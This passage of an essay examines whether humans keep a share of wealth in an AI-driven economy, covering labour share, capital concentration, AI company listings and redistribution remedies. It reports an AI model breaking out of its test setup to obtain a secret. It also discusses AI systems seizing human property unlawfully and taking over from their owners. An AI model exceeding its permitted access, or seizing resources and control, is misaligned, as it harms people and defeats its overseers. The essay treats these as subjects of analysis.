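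The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train their systems to persist with hard problems. In one security test, OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a server that had failed to start. It found a misconfigured control system, launched a new copy of the server and had it print the secret. A more easygoing AI would be less useful, and a company that built one would go on to build a more persistent one. Persistence in a test is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, but the argument requires only one such AI among many powerful systems.

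Hanson's argument does not depend on charity, though. Arnault routinely pays $77 bills because refusing would cost him more. A small claim is safer if lawbreaking is punished, since even a modest penalty would outweigh a gain of 4.5 parts in ten billion. But that fraction covers only Earth's sunlight, and under the tiny-slice objection humans would keep much more. In the earlier illustration, they still own 5.6 per cent of all wealth after ten doublings, a fraction more than a hundred million times as large. An AI civilisation might leave Earth its sunlight and still find a claim of that size worth breaking the law to seize.

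## What today's economy shows about who would hold the slice

Even if courts protected property perfectly, that would not help people who have none. If wages disappear, each person's income will depend on what that person owns, and most people own very little. The tiny-slice objection, however, treats humans as a single owner.

### Wages and wealth today

Workers already receive a shrinking share of American income. In businesses outside farming, their share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series began in 1947 and stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*. The Commerce Department's measure, which counts pay and benefits across the whole economy, fell to 49.6 percent in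 the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

AI can explain only a small part of this decline. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates it to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so about 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 had gone long before ChatGPT existed. Phillips points to workers' weaker bargaining position over the past five years. Economists have blamed the older decline on globalisation, dominant firms and earlier kinds of automation, and they have no agreed estimate of what AI has added.

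The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are a much smaller group. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give these figures for American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

About 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, estimates that the richest tenth of people worldwide own about three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own about 2 per cent.

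In the earlier illustration, human wealth grew 58-fold while the human share fell to 5.6 per cent. Someone who began with $10,000 in shares would end with $580,000 if those shares kept pace with the average, but someone who began with no wealth would still have none.

Owning a home may not help much either, beyond saving the owner rent. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but houses aren't used to make computers or robots, and little of a house's price is for land. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Few homeowners therefore own enough land to live on the rent it might earn in an AI economy.

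### Why capital could outgrow wages

Economist Trammell and podcast host Patel start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing until a war or a reckless heir breaks up the fortunes. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. As long as machines need people to run them, adding machines makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. Investment by the rich therefore raised wages and lowered the returns on capital.

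The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when their relative prices change. In the standard formula,

capital share / labour share = c · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is capital, L is labour and c is a constant. Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income, and capital per worker then rises fourfold. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls to 14 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to 57 per cent, and after a hundredfold increase it would reach 87 per cent.

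Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports a low σ for the American economy. They expect AI to push σ above 1, because robots that can do every job stay useful however few workers there are. The estimates cannot test this because they all come from economies where firms needed people.

Once nearly all income comes from capital, differences between owners compound, and a family that spent its capital could never earn it back by working. Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient might settle at around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. But the rich tend to save more, and some of the best investments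 are open only to them, so the gap would keep widening.

Inequality of this kind does not refute the tiny-slice objection. Suppose one family's capital grows by 45 per cent a year and another's by 40 per cent. After 20 years the first family has doubled its wealth relative to the second, but the second is still more than 800 times richer than when it started. The people in trouble are those who start with nothing, or with so little that they have to spend it before it can grow.

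Many of them live in poor countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because their workers became much more productive once they got modern equipment and methods. If robots can do the same work anywhere, that advantage disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but only a little of the world's income comes from natural resources. Foreigners also own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

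### Would wages really disappear?

The economist Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* that a rising capital share need not reach 100 per cent. For the labour share to vanish, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit relative to labour. Capital can keep growing this way only if each additional machine earns enough to cover both the return savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3 per cent a year, and the machine's loss of value, which is faster when technology improves faster. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, a new machine must earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks the capital share might instead settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

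Labour's share matters a great deal to people without capital. If labour kept 20 per cent of an economy ten times today's size, total wages would be about four times what they are now. Hanson's 1998 model rules out this outcome because it assumes that machines can perfectly replace workers, which Albrecht considers extreme.

Trammell has himself set out another way in which wages might survive, in the Forethought essay on automation. People may want some things, such as a concert, precisely because a person provides them. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

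u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But machines multiply while people do not, and each extra machine-made good is worth less than the last. If L stays at 1 and prices follow the value of the last unit, human services take 12 per cent of spending when K is 2, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10.

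Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Natural beaches and patented goods would be scarce, as human work would be. Armies, lawyers and advertisers could absorb almost any amount of capital, because each side wants to outspend its rivals. People also have limited time, so they might skip even a free human performance if machine-made entertainment became good enough. Wages in the American arts, entertainment and recreation sector are currently worth less than 0.6 per cent of GDP, and a few stars might collect most of any increase. People pay extra for live music and handmade goods today, but human work still produces most things, so this is weak evidence about what they would buy if it produced almost nothing.

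### Buying into AI growth

People with savings could protect themselves by buying shares in the companies that gain from AI. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that index funds would be enough. These funds hold the companies on a published list, whereas rapid technological change creates new firms and kinds of asset that outsiders struggle to value. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. But they also suggest that a fund holding many ordinary companies might capture much of the benefit of AI, since most of the gains from railways went to people who traded goods by rail rather than to the railways' owners.

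In the debate over Davidson's post, Duvenaud added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. He saw this largely as an unintended result of laws meant to protect consumers. Another participant replied that such laws restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they give AI systems no advantage. Duvenaud answered that the few AI systems inside successful firms could copy themselves and build on their position. His critics did not see why people with the same access and good AI advisers would fall behind, and thought wealth would more likely concentrate among the humans allowed to invest.

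Duvenaud's example is now partly out of date. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the most of any company so far (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 21 December it will join the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds copy (MarketWatch, 2026, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*). OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), and the company plans to list in 2027.

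Index funds can therefore buy into a new giant within about a month of its listing, but by then much of the growth has already happened. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that a price of $114.99 valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. This implies that the company was already worth more than $1.4 trillion at the offer price of $83, and that the 980 million shares on sale were less than 6 per cent of it. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of those shares for small investors, which is about 1 per cent of the company. Those investors also took on considerable risk. Stan reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion between January and September, although a single exceptional charge accounted for much of the loss.

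### Few owners, all of them human

AI systems cannot own property under current law. Whatever an AI system earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. AI systems may still be able to control property without owning it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let software control a limited liability company with no human members. An AI agent can also hold the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, which gives it control of the money.

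If AI systems own nothing and do what their owners want, the human share stays at 100 per cent, but most people could still end up destitute. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that only a small fraction of humans would own the capital that earns all the income, and that AI systems would invest it for them. Nobody would have to seize power for this to happen, because the owners could let markets run while everyone else lost their wages.

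Davidson finds it hard to see how these few people would then lose control to their own AI systems. Truthful AI advisers would warn them where competition was leading. The owners would be few enough to negotiate, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each would have a reason to keep agreements. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that some owners might knowingly accept a century of wealth in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards, and that each such bargain would put pressure on rivals to do the same. On either account, most people would have lost their incomes long before any such takeover.

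### What the remedies need from the state

Redistribution should become easier in one respect. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they have a reason to work, and Trammell and Patel point out that full automation removes the need for this incentive. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep serving people they no longer need, so it matters how long each remedy depends on a government's goodwill.

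Cash benefits funded by taxes need new revenue every year. The taxes also require cooperation between countries, because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor reinvests all returns in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, and within a year at a 100 per cent return.

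Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would not stop owners from spending their money instead of investing it. If they did, firms would have fewer machines, and wages would fall. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth but think it is still worthwhile. Albrecht's concern about wages matters less the closer wages get to zero.

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them from its returns. The state must first acquire the shares, but after that it does not have to fight private owners over every payment. The state can still keep the money instead of paying it out. Alaska has long paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help the state budget. Trammell and Patel consider an extreme version in which the state owns all capital and AI entrepreneurs compete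 to use it. This arrangement could share income equally, but citizens would have no independent wealth if the government turned against them.

Giving shares directly to citizens takes one large decision, and after that it depends mainly on courts to protect property. The United States does something like this on a small scale, by putting $1,000 into an account invested in American shares for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028. If the value of those shares grew 58-fold, each child would have $58,000.

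The main danger is that people would sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to control the firms. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend such assets, which would again give the state a role. Even so, a government could hand out shares now, while it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, whereas cash benefits depend on what governments choose to do once they no longer need either.

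People in poor countries would gain little from any of these policies if each government provided only for its own citizens. They would need rich countries to give them money or shares, which Trammell and Patel consider even more utopian than a worldwide tax on capital.
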